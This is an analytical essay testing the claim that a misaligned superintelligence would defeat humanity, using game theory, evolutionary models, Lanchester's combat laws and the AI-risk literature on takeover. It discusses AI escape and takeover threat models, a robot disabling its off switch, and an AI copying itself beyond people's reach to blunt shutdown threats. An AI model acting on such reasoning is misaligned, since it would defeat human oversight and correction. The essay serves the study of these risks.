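# Does the more intelligent side win? Evidence from theory, games, biology, history and AI systems, and what it means for caution about AI

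## The argument that a superintelligence would defeat humanity

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, and researchers disagree about when one will. Many people who urge caution about AI argue that if a superintelligence pursued goals its makers did not intend, and people tried to stop it, the people would lose. This argument relies on a general rule that the more intelligent side wins. The usual illustrations are humanity's dominance over the other apes and a chess master's record against weaker players. Game theorists, biologists, military historians and AI researchers all have evidence that bears on the rule, though few collected it for this purpose.

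### The premises

Writers state the argument with different emphases and usually leave part of it unspoken. In full it runs roughly like this:

1. People will build a superintelligence.
2. At least one superintelligence will be misaligned, meaning that it will pursue goals that conflict with what its makers or users intend.
3. Those goals will bring it into conflict with people, who will try to correct it or switch it off.
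4. Real conflicts leave a great deal of headroom: it is possible to do much better in them than the best people now do.
5. With comparable resources, the more intelligent side usually wins.
6. A large enough lead in intelligence defeats any resource advantage that people would have, whether in numbers, equipment, territory, money or legal authority.
7. So AI systems would gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, an outcome that writers on the subject call takeover.

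What people will build and what goals it will have are separate questions from who would win. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) showed how a conflict could start without any malice in the machine. He described a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so disabling the switch serves the objective. This argument is about motive and applies to weak and powerful robots alike, though a weak one would fail.

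The premise about headroom gets less attention than it deserves. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, does state the premise, which is that greater skill matters only where there is a large and complex space of strategies to search. An adult who has learned noughts and crosses, for example, can draw against any opponent. The website describes the real world as "plenty complex", which is surely true of the world as a whole but less obviously true of each particular conflict. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, separates how much more capable than humans an AI could become from how easily it could get there, and reports that experts disagree on both.

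### From Turing to "We'd Lose"

This conclusion is older than the field of AI. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In another 1951 remark, which Russell quoted in his talk, Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species should feel greatly humbled.

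The statistician I. J. Good described how the lead might grow. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good supported building one, and his paper opens, in the quotations collected by organism.earth, with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

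In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a growing lead would put one party above all the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should overtake the world when no team of human toolmakers had managed it. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose group built computer tools to help it build better tools, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought it had not pulled ahead because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky emphasized cumulative advantage (earlier wins make later wins easier) and the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought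 these explained why human brains succeeded and Engelbart failed. He also insisted that a mind more powerful than every other need not be hostile, which is why the argument needs misalignment as a separate premise.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He compared humans to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, and argued that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on the superintelligence. He wrote that humans have one advantage, which is that they make the first move. Three years later, Russell named the comparison "the gorilla problem". In *Human Compatible* (2019), he described the task that follows from it, which he calls the problem of control, as "retaining absolute power over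 machines that are more powerful than us".

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the conclusion most bluntly. The sixth chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "We'd Lose". It discusses how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological lead. Turing and Good had taken only a sentence or so to get from greater intelligence to control.

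This literature relies heavily on the gorilla comparison to persuade readers, but the comparison is a single case with several causes mixed together. Humans have better brains than gorillas, but they also have larger numbers, better weapons and far better organisation, and biologists and anthropologists dispute how much of the outcome each explains. AISafety.info tries to remove the effect of numbers by claiming that humans would beat the world's chimpanzees even if the two groups were the same size. That is very likely right, but the humans in the example presumably keep their guns. What the example supports depends heavily on whether guns count as a resource or as stored-up intelligence.

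### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The standard reply to sceptics who ask how a superintelligence would win is that one can predict a victory without being able to describe how it will happen. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates this with a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would pick the one that looked best to him, so his guess in any given position would be the same for both. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still make a testable prediction that Kasparov will win.

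His other example is a drive to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict the driver's turn at any junction but is confident of arriving, because the driver wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the idea more exact. Its example is an observer who assigns a probability to each legal move, at every turn, of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997. If there are twenty legal moves and the observer can do no better than 5% for each, the probabilities can still be well calibrated. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those same probabilities. The observer has the same expectations of both programs on any single turn, but expects to do far worse against Deep Blue over a whole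 game.

An observer should respond differently to a surprising move from Deep Blue than to one from RandomBlue. Deep Blue plays a move z only when it estimates that z gives a better chance of winning than every alternative y (EU(z) > EU(y) for all y other than z). A surprising move from Deep Blue therefore suggests that it has found something the observer missed, and the observer should expect to do worse than before. A surprising move from RandomBlue is most likely just a bad move. Real observers need this indirect reasoning because they lack the computing power to work out every continuation.

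This seems to me the soundest part of the whole argument, but it covers less ground than people sometimes claim for it.

Arbital notes that the argument breaks down in domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that a chess program baffles a novice on the board, but the novice knows quite well what the program can and cannot do in the wider world.

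The starting position also matters. Kasparov and Mr. G begin with equal forces. If Kasparov started without his queen, we would be less confident that he would win and might even expect him to lose, but we couldn't work out how much his chances had fallen from the reasoning about unpredictable moves. Likewise, the driver can reach the airport only if a road leads there. People also know from Kasparov's long record of games that he is the better player, but there is no record of open conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence.

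### Three claims that need different evidence

Three distinct claims are often made together. The equal-resources claim is that the more intelligent side usually wins when both sides have comparable resources. The overriding claim is that a large enough lead in intelligence would overcome any resource advantage humans had. The caution claim is that the chance of losing to AI is high enough to justify costly precautions.

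Contests between evenly equipped sides can test the equal-resources claim if someone measured each side's skill beforehand. The claim gains support if measured skill predicts the winner across many kinds of contest, and loses support if skill stops mattering once both sides are competent, or if luck matters much more. A few upsets do little to weaken the claim, because it is only about what usually happens. "Comparable resources" has to mean comparable at the start, because a cleverer side with enough time may use its intelligence to gain money and weapons. Someone who compared the two sides only late in the conflict would then attribute the victory to the weapons.

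Evidence for the claim that greater intelligence overrides "any resource advantage" has to come from contests between sides with unequal resources, and it has to show roughly how many extra soldiers, pieces or dollars a given lead in skill can offset. The claim is more plausible if the offset keeps growing as the lead grows, and less plausible if it levels off or if some positions are lost however well the side with fewer resources plays. One clear case of a hopeless position would refute the claim as a universal law. Its defenders could then limit it to the advantages people would actually have against an AI, and that narrower version is the one worth testing.

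A precaution is worth taking when the reduction in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the size of the disaster, outweighs the precaution's drawbacks. Someone who thinks the overriding claim has a 50% chance of being true, or much less, can therefore still accept the caution claim. An AI might also win without overriding any human advantage, if people had already given it resources of its own. Evidence against the caution claim would have to show that the chance of losing is very small, that the proposed precautions would not reduce it, or that their drawbacks are too great.

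### When "intelligent" just means "successful"

All of this requires a way to tell which side is more intelligent before the fight is over. In May 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described a definition that doesn't provide one. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, which in effect made it the same as power. Someone pointed out that on this definition Donald Trump is the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind, and Patel conceded that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

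The larger argument is flawed because it switches between two meanings of intelligence: whatever makes a party get its way, and skill at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Under the first meaning, the more intelligent side wins by definition, and no war or chess match could show otherwise. But superb results in mathematics and programming don't establish that a system is intelligent in that sense.

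Careful writers come close to defining intelligence as power. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. Russell then reasons that human intelligence gives people power over other species, that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that they will then face the problem of keeping power over far more powerful entities. Because the two definitions are so similar, the inference from intelligence to power can seem to need no evidence. It does need evidence on a more charitable reading, where intelligence is how well an agent chooses among the options it has, since a brilliant prisoner in a locked cell would then be intelligent but powerless.

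Patel also considered the opposite definition, on which intelligence is something like skill with abstract concepts. By that definition, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists do not run the world. He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate, and that training AI systems to be good at valuable tasks such as coding does not give them much of either. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and thinks this is a better picture than a single AI outthinking humanity.

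The point about definitions seems right. The point about physicists proves less than it appears to. Top politicians have also had ambition, charm and luck, and a trait can matter a great deal even if the most powerful person doesn't have the most of it. Few people would expect someone with an IQ of 70 to become president. Patel's examples also come from within the human range, whereas the overriding claim concerns a lead far outside it. His alternative isn't much comfort either, since people can lose control to many cooperating AI systems as well as to one. Patel is still right that legal authority and public trust are resources, that people hold nearly all of them at the start, and that cleverness does not automatically confer them.

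From here on, intelligence means skill at finding actions that achieve goals, measured independently of who wins the conflict in question. One way to measure it is to give different agents the same problems, information, tools and time, and compare how they do. The measure can include results from earlier contests, as chess ratings do, but not the result of the contest being studied. Stalin's intelligence is an open question under this definition, because it depends on what other people would have achieved from his position. Cognitive ability is narrower and means what standard mental tests measure in people. Power is the ability to change one's environment, from any source, such as skill, wealth, weapons, allies or authority.

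Russell warns that AI capabilities vary so much between kinds of task that a single scale of intelligence does not apply to them. Calling a system "more intelligent" when it is superb at some tasks and poor at others has no clear meaning until someone specifies which tasks matter in the conflict. The definition of superintelligence avoids this problem by requiring superiority at nearly all tasks, presumably including persuasion and political judgement.

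### What counts as a conflict, and as winning

Two parties are in conflict when they cannot both get what they want and at least one of them acts to stop the other. A party wins to the extent that it gets what it wanted despite the opposition. Conflicts in this sense include wars, chess games, lawsuits, takeover bids and attempts to shut down a program that is copying itself elsewhere. Conflict between an AI and humanity is not inevitable. AISafety.info suggests that a weak AI with ambitions might just obey, and that one roughly as powerful as humanity might make deals.

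Complete victory is a demanding standard. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the situation, since one that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

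An AI could therefore do enormous harm without being able to rule. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A common threshold for catastrophe is ten million deaths. If an AI attacked too early, killed hundreds of millions of people and perished, it would have won nothing, but people would hardly call the result a human victory. Sotala also describes an AI that turns on its creators for a smaller aim, such as the freedom to act on its own and fend off more powerful AI systems. It might succeed completely while human governments stayed in place.

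People could also lose control without a fight. Russell asks, according to The Next Web, whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among machines with substantially greater intelligence. A society that gradually handed its decisions to such machines, and was content to do so, would have given up both. This would not be a takeover, which requires AI systems to gain control against human wishes, but it would become one if people later tried to take the decisions back and could not.

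## Game theory: when better reasoning helps, does nothing, or hurts

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. A game theorist describes a conflict by listing the players, the moves open to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of moves. This helps test the equal-resources claim, because two players can have the same moves and stakes while one reasons better. Whether the better reasoner gains anything depends on the game.

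### Games of pure opposition

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Matching pennies is about the simplest. Two players choose heads or tails at the same moment. One of them, the matcher, wins a penny if the choices agree and loses a penny if they differ. These are the matcher's payoffs:

| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher plays heads** | +1 | −1 |
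| **Matcher plays tails** | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin every round. The matcher's average payoff is then ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0 whether it plays heads or tails, so even a superintelligent matcher would average zero.

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which shows that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a safe level of this kind, called its value, v. One player can mix moves at random to earn at least v on average whatever the other does, and the other can mix moves to concede no more than v on average. In matching pennies v is 0, but a player who uses one fixed, predictable move can be sure of only −1, so a cleverer opponent who predicts it can win up to one penny a round.

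The theorem guarantees the weaker side only the value of the game, which can be a loss. In chess, a player with a lone king usually loses to a king and queen, however well they play. The weaker side also has to find the safe strategy. Chess has one in principle, but nobody can compute it, so its existence doesn't protect human players.

People can find the best strategy in noughts and crosses, which has fewer than 6,000 legal positions, so the game has no headroom for better play. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies forecasts and arguments about AI, treats headroom as an open question for the tasks that would matter in a conflict. She lists several reasons why a task might have little of it. People may already be close to the best possible performance, or they may already have most of the value (forks, for example, are about as good as they can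 be). The task may also be so hard that extra ability soon stops helping. For example, weather is chaotic, and she doubts that an AI could forecast it much further ahead than people can.

She expects more headroom where thinking time is the bottleneck, where people use clumsy mental methods, and in contests, where a small edge over the opponent stays valuable however good both sides become. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she does not think this is obvious. Her point about contests does not apply to all of them, since noughts and crosses always ends in a draw once both players play perfectly.

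Real opponents make mistakes, and a better reasoner can exploit them even in a game that can't be won against perfect play. In noughts and crosses, the first player can open in a corner, on an edge or in the centre, and all three lead to a draw between perfect players. But only one of the eight possible replies to a corner opening, the centre square, avoids a forced loss. Minimax gives the three openings the same value because it assumes perfect play, although the corner is the best choice against a careless opponent.

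Likewise, someone who plays heads 60% of the time in matching pennies loses an average of 0.2 pennies a round (0.6 − 0.4) to a matcher who notices and always plays heads. A matcher who keeps tossing a fair coin only breaks even on average against the same opponent. To exploit a pattern, the matcher has to become predictable too, and an opponent who set the pattern as a trap can then switch to tails.

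### How much more memory it takes

A player who cannot toss a coin every round must rely on being hard to predict, and how hard depends on both players' memories. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) works out how much more memory one player needs before the extra memory helps. Each player chooses a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the machine's move and, together with the opponent's move, the next state. The number of states measures the machine's memory. A player may pick the machine at random, but the machine itself plays without randomness. Each player's payoff is their average per round over infinitely many rounds.

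Suppose the weaker player has n states and the stronger player has Q(n). Ben-Porath proved that if ln Q(n)/n goes to zero as n grows, the average payoff approaches the value of the one-round game. Any polynomial satisfies this condition, so a player with n² or even n¹⁰ states gains nothing in the limit from the larger memory.

The weaker player can do this by drawing a list of n moves at random, using the safe odds, before the game and building a machine that repeats the list forever. From any one starting state, the stronger machine can do much better than the value against only a tiny fraction of the possible lists, and this fraction falls exponentially as n rises. The stronger machine might be in any of Q(n) states when the list begins, so the share of lists it can exploit from at least one of them is at most Q(n) times that fraction. This limit goes to zero as n rises unless Q(n) grows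 exponentially.

The stronger player wins if its memory is exponentially larger. Ben-Porath described a machine that identifies which n-state machine it faces and then plays the best reply to it. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) found that effective prediction in matching pennies becomes possible when the larger machine has close to 2ⁿ states. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) showed that a machine of roughly that size can beat every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds, and that a much smaller one cannot. For an opponent with 100 states, that size is about 10³⁰ states.

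The weaker side's margin of safety looks enormous largely because it is measured in states. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible states, so 2¹⁰⁰ states is only 100 bits, roughly enough to store a list of 100 coin tosses, which any laptop can do. The opponent must be unable to store the whole list, or the weaker player must be able to toss a new coin each round, for the weaker player to be safe. Ben-Porath also assumed that both players choose perfectly among the machines they are allowed. The theorem therefore leaves out differences in how well players choose, which is presumably where a lead in intelligence would mostly show up.

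A stronger player may also run out of time before it learns to play well against its opponent. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, by Fortnow and Whang, studies how many rounds this learning takes when the opponent is an unknown automaton. In matching pennies, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton, but in the prisoner's dilemma it can grow exponentially. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

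The proof of the exponential result uses a machine that works like a combination lock. It defects until its opponent has played one particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. An opponent who finds the sequence earns 4 a round, and one who hasn't found it earns at most 1. A machine with 31 states can store a 30-move sequence, and any search method will miss some sequence for at least the first 2³⁰ rounds, about a billion. Better reasoning doesn't help here, because the machine's moves before it unlocks give no clue to the sequence.

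### Chicken

Most serious conflicts are not zero-sum, since both sides would rather avoid a catastrophe. The standard model is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each must choose whether to swerve. In this table A's payoff comes first:

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A drives straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Let p be the probability A assigns to B driving straight. A's expected payoff is −p from swerving and (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, from driving straight, so swerving is better whenever p is above one in ten.

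Now suppose B throws the steering wheel out of the window while A is watching. B can no longer swerve, so A gets −1 by swerving or −10 by going straight. A swerves, and B gets +1. B has gained by giving up an option. Someone deciding alone could not gain this way, because they could simply ignore an unwanted option. In matching pennies, showing a move in advance loses the round. B does not need to make A certain that B can't turn. With these payoffs, A should swerve if there is an 11% chance of it.

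Better foresight can hurt a player in Chicken. Suppose A can predict B's choice perfectly and B knows it. If B intends to swerve, A will drive straight and B will get −1. If B intends to drive straight, A will swerve and B will get +1. So B drives straight, and A swerves and gets −1. A would do better if B thought A was too slow or too distracted to notice what B was doing. In matching pennies, the same ability to predict B would let A win every round.

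In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling centred his account of bargaining on the idea that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. One of his examples is union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that the officials cannot settle for less than they promised. Similarly, an army that burns the bridges behind it shows the enemy that it will have to stand and fight.

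A commitment of this kind works only if it is hard to undo and the other side learns of it in time to give way. A driver who throws away the steering wheel without the other driver noticing only makes a crash more likely. If both drivers do it at once, both get −10. Schelling also noted that someone who cannot receive a threat is partly protected from it, so being well informed can be a disadvantage too.

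### The tyranny of the weak

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), Gilboa and Samet proved a result about a contest between a strong reasoner and a weak one. The weak player must use a finite automaton, while the strong player may use any strategy. The players repeat the same game forever, and each cares only about the long-run average payoff.

They also required the automaton to be connected, meaning that play can lead from any of its states to any other. Fortnow and Whang explain that without this condition the automaton could be "vengeful" and punish the strong player forever for one early move. No strategy could then be best against every automaton, because the strong player would have no safe way to find out which moves to avoid. If the automaton is connected, the strong player can recover from any early mistake, so it can experiment, learn how the automaton works and then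 play the best reply. Learning this way doesn't lower its average payoff, because a finite number of bad rounds doesn't change an average over infinitely many.

This gives the strong player a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every automaton the weak player might choose. But the weak player then knows in advance that the strong player will use it, and can choose an automaton against which the strong player does best by conceding. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail.

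Three states are enough to do it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with Fortnow and Whang's payoffs. In the first state, "demand", the machine defects until its opponent cooperates, and then moves to "reward". There it cooperates for one round. If the opponent cooperates as well, the machine returns to "demand", and if the opponent defects, it moves to "penalty". In "penalty" it defects until the opponent cooperates and then goes back to "demand". The strong player's main options work out as follows:

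| Strong player's policy | Strong player's average | Machine's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate, but defect in "reward" | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

The strong player's best reply is to cooperate every time and accept 1.5, even though each player would get 3 if both always cooperated. Once the strong player has learned the machine's rules, further thought won't find a better reply.

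In zero-sum games the strong player regains the advantage, because no concession would suit both players and so the weak player has nothing to demand. Gilboa and Samet proved that the strong player can limit any automaton to the payoff it could guarantee with a fixed, foreseeable move. In matching pennies this is −1 a round.

The surprising blackmail result relies on some strong assumptions. Fortnow and Whang showed that the learning can take exponentially many rounds, which matters a great deal to anyone who values near-term payoffs more than distant ones. The weak player has to fix the machine once and never reconsider. Choosing the machine also takes a fair amount of intelligence, because whoever chooses it has to work out the best reply to it. The weak player benefits from a commitment that the strong player cannot make, and limited reasoning alone would not have produced the three-state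 machine.

### Would evolution favour the better reasoner?

If better reasoning usually helped, we would expect better reasoners to spread through a population. *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) tests this with a model in which people meet at random and play the same game repeatedly. Each "dumb" player always makes the same move. Level-1 smart players know how the dumb players behave and choose a sensible move in response. Level-2 players can also predict the level-1 players, and so on. Each type's share of the population grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below.

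Stahl proved that a move dies out if no reasonable belief about what others will do could justify it. But dumb players whose one move happens to be a good one survive. If the mix of moves in the population settles down, every level, including the dumb players, keeps some share of the population, and no level takes over. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a born defector does as well as someone who has deduced that defecting is the best move. Stahl writes that "being right is just as good as being smart". If thinking lowers a player's payoff, and lowers it more at each higher level, the cleverest types die out. He left open what happens when the mix never settles and there is no highest level.

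Stahl acknowledged the objection that his players face only one game. He conjectured that smart players would do better if the game kept changing, but he thought this would be unfair to the dumb players, who could evolve a separate habit for each game. That reply is weaker than he suggests, because three possible moves and 20 games allow 3²⁰ sets of habits, about 3.5 billion, and evolution can select a good set only if someone in the population already has it. He suggested that cruder habits, each covering many similar games, might do nearly as well. Even so, his dumb players succeed because many earlier rounds have weeded out the ones who were wrong. A first conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would have no earlier rounds, so Stahl's result gives the side that reasons worse little reason for confidence.

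Mohlin (2009) studied unfamiliar games using models in which players differ in how many steps ahead they think about each other. He also allowed players to have partial knowledge of an opponent's type. Under assumptions he considers plausible, evolution still leads to a mixture of fairly unsophisticated types. This fits the experiments he cites, in which people facing a new game do not reason all the way to an equilibrium.

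Banerjee and Weibull's *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior* (1995) models the smart players differently. As Stahl describes an early draft, they take the dumb players' behaviour as given and play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Stahl objected that a game may have several equilibria, and that assuming the smart players all settle on the same one takes for granted coordination that the theory ought to explain.

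In Chicken, the outcome can depend heavily on what the clever players know about the others. Suppose a population contains thinkers and hard-wired drivers who never swerve, and the thinkers recognise a hard-wired driver on sight. When two thinkers meet, they toss a coin for who swerves, and average 0. A thinker always gives way to a hard-wired driver, so the thinker gets −1 and the hard-wired driver gets 1. Two hard-wired drivers crash and get −10 each. If the hard-wired drivers are a share x of the population, they average (1 − x) − 10x, and the thinkers average −x. The two are equal when x is 10%. Below that share, the hard-wired drivers do better than the thinkers and multiply, so the thinkers can never get rid of them. Above it, the hard-wired drivers crash into each other too often to take over.

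### What the cleverer side can do about it

In all of these examples the weaker player commits and the stronger one adapts, but the theory doesn't require this. A clever driver can throw away the wheel too, and may think of it sooner, so that the slower driver has to swerve. Speed and foresight help a player commit first. A player who expects blackmail can also adopt a policy of refusing before the other side has chosen its machine. If a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could make a credible promise to defect forever against any machine built to take more than an equal share, the three-state machine would earn 1 a round and nobody would have a reason to build it. Making that promise means giving up the dominant strategy, and it will lower the player's payoff if someone has already built the machine.

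Detecting bluffs helps a driver less than one might expect. Most drivers who claim that they cannot turn are presumably lying, and a clever opponent who can tell will keep going and win. But the same skill makes the opponent more likely to believe, and so yield to, a driver who really has thrown away the wheel.

The most powerful response is to change the game. Suppose A pads the car so heavily that a crash would give A a payoff of −0.5 instead of −10. Driving straight at a committed opponent is now better for A than swerving, which gives −1, and the crash would still be disastrous for B. A could also stop watching the road, or bribe B's mechanic to fit a second steering wheel. A much more intelligent player would probably be good at finding moves that the other side did not know existed. A payoff table leaves out this skill because whoever draws up the table has already listed the moves.

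Strength can also be a disadvantage in conflicts with more than two sides. In a truel, a duel between three people, the two better shots often have reason to aim at each other first. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* notes that the weakest player has the best chance of survival in many versions, though it also constructs one in which the strongest does. Marksmanship is a narrower skill than intelligence, but any party could face the same problem if its rivals can all see that it is the most dangerous.

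Whether people could use any of this against an AI system depends on whether they could make a crash harmful to it. Threatening to destroy the data centres it runs on, even though this would also do people great harm, might work as a commitment in Chicken while the system has no copies elsewhere. If the system can copy itself to places people cannot reach, losing the data centres would harm it much less. War between states raises similar questions about threats and bargaining, which also bear on the case for caution.

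## Models of force, growth and prediction: how much skill offsets how many resources

To test the overriding claim, we need to know how much skill offsets a given disadvantage in resources. Payoff tables don't include this exchange rate. Military theorists and economists have written formulas for it, but their results differ enormously.

### Lanchester's two laws

The best-known formulas come from *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), a book by the English engineer Frederick Lanchester. Picture a battle between R red units and G green ones in which every unit can see the enemy and shoot at it. Each red unit destroys ρ green units an hour, and each green unit destroys γ red ones. The two sides then shrink at these rates:

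dR/dt = −γG and dG/dt = −ρR

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides the second equation by the first and integrates to show that ρR² − γG² stays constant throughout the battle. If that constant is positive, red can never reach zero, so red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality per unit times the square of its numbers, which is known as the square law. Under the linear law, strength is quality per unit times numbers.

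Suppose 1,000 green units face 3,000 red ones. Under the linear law, green needs three times red's quality per unit to fight to a draw, because 3 × 1,000 = 3,000. Under the square law it needs nine times, because 9 × 1,000² = 3,000². The square law applies to aimed fire, where three red units can shoot at each green unit while green's fire is spread over three times as many targets.

The linear law applies when one of those benefits disappears. In hand-to-hand fighting, soldiers at the back can't reach the enemy, so extra numbers only replace losses. It also applies when artillery fires blindly into an area, because a larger force has more guns but gives the enemy's shells more to hit.

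Tactics can also change how much quality is needed to offset numbers. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units and green's are three times as effective. Red wins if everyone fights at once, but if green can fight the two halves of the red force separately, green wins with nearly 60% of its units left. Fighting an enemy in N equal parts, one after another, divides its fighting strength by N. The 1,000 green units would need only three times red's quality to match three successive groups of 1,000. Against ten successive groups of 300, green would win with equal quality and have about 316 units left.

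In the model, quality per unit is a kill rate, which depends on weapons and training as well as judgement. A more intelligent commander might have no better rifles than the enemy, and gain mainly by arranging the fight so that the enemy cannot use its numbers. In the Wagon Box Fight of 1867, as Johnson and MacKay (2015) describe it, American soldiers faced 25 times their number of Native American fighters, but several soldiers could fire at once on anyone who squeezed into the front rank. A large force with competent commanders will try to avoid such a position, so this tactic is not always available.

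MacKay also considers a few very effective units facing a huge enemy force. The small force has targets everywhere, while most of the enemy cannot fire at them, so the early fighting is closer to the linear law even with aimed fire. Once the larger force has shrunk enough, the square law may apply again, and the smaller side can still lose.

### How well the laws fit battles

The choice of law can decide which side a model predicts will win. *Geek of the week*, a post on the Australian defence-policy blog The Strategist, describes simulations of an air war over Taiwan by the research organisation RAND. American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average 4.7 times as effective as Chinese ones, but China flew 3.7 times as many sorties on the first day. The linear law favours the Americans and Taiwanese because 4.7 is more than 3.7, but the square law favours China because it squares the advantage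 in numbers, and 3.7² is about 13.7. China did win a great many of the simulations.

Real air combat does not seem to follow the square law, even though Lanchester intended the law for it. Horwood, MacKay and Price found that data from several air campaigns did not fit the law. Attack and defence differed in a way that Lanchester's symmetrical equations leave out.

The record on land is no better. J. H. Engel's early study of Iwo Jima found that computed American casualties matched actual ones reasonably well, but later studies gave less support, according to the Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that compiles combat data. The institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on land battles and concludes that none established the square law and that the linear law did hardly better. Seven of the nine use only the Second World War battles of Kursk and the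 Ardennes, so the tests are less independent than their number suggests. Researchers have disagreed about which law fits even those two battles best. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) attributes this to the fact that many versions of the equations fit about equally well and none fits very well.

*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports an earlier analysis of Kursk that counted only the troops fighting each day. The linear law explained 62% of the variation in losses and the square law 29%. When the researchers who did that analysis split the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawals, all the laws explained about 80%, but so did a model that ignored force sizes and used only the average losses in each phase. Losses apparently depended more on what the armies were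 doing than on how many soldiers they had.

Pincombe and colleagues found stronger evidence against the square law in their own test on Kursk. The law implies that the Soviets' share of the losses should have fallen on days when they had more troops relative to the Germans, but it rose. Lanchester's equations also use the number of soldiers as a measure of how much shooting there is, but for most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans used was unrelated to how many German soldiers were fighting.

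MacKay partly defends the square law by arguing that it describes battles in which everyone fights everyone at once, and that nobody keeps good daily records of such battles. The good records that exist more likely cover many small engagements. That may be true, but it leaves the law with little evidence in its favour. I would use the law to understand why concentration helps, but would not rely on the figure of nine for any real conflict.

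### A formula for the chance of winning

Lanchester's equations always give the same winner from the same starting numbers. Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and wars usually want a probability instead, and they calculate it with a contest success function. A common version is:

p = a·xʳ / (a·xʳ + yʳ)

Here p is one side's chance of winning, x is its resources and y is its rival's. The exponent r measures how strongly resources count, and a is the side's relative skill. With equal resources, a side with a = 10 has ten-to-one odds of winning, or about a 91% chance.

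The formula is easier to understand when written as odds: p/(1 − p) = a·(x/y)ʳ. Suppose one side has ten times the skill and the other has a hundred times the resources. At r = 1 the odds are 10/100, so the skilled side wins about 9% of the time. At r = 0.5, the hundredfold resource advantage counts only as its square root, ten, so the two advantages cancel and each side wins half the time.

| r | Chance of winning with tenfold skill against 100 times the resources | Skill needed for an even chance |
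|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10 times |
| 1 | 9% | 100 times |
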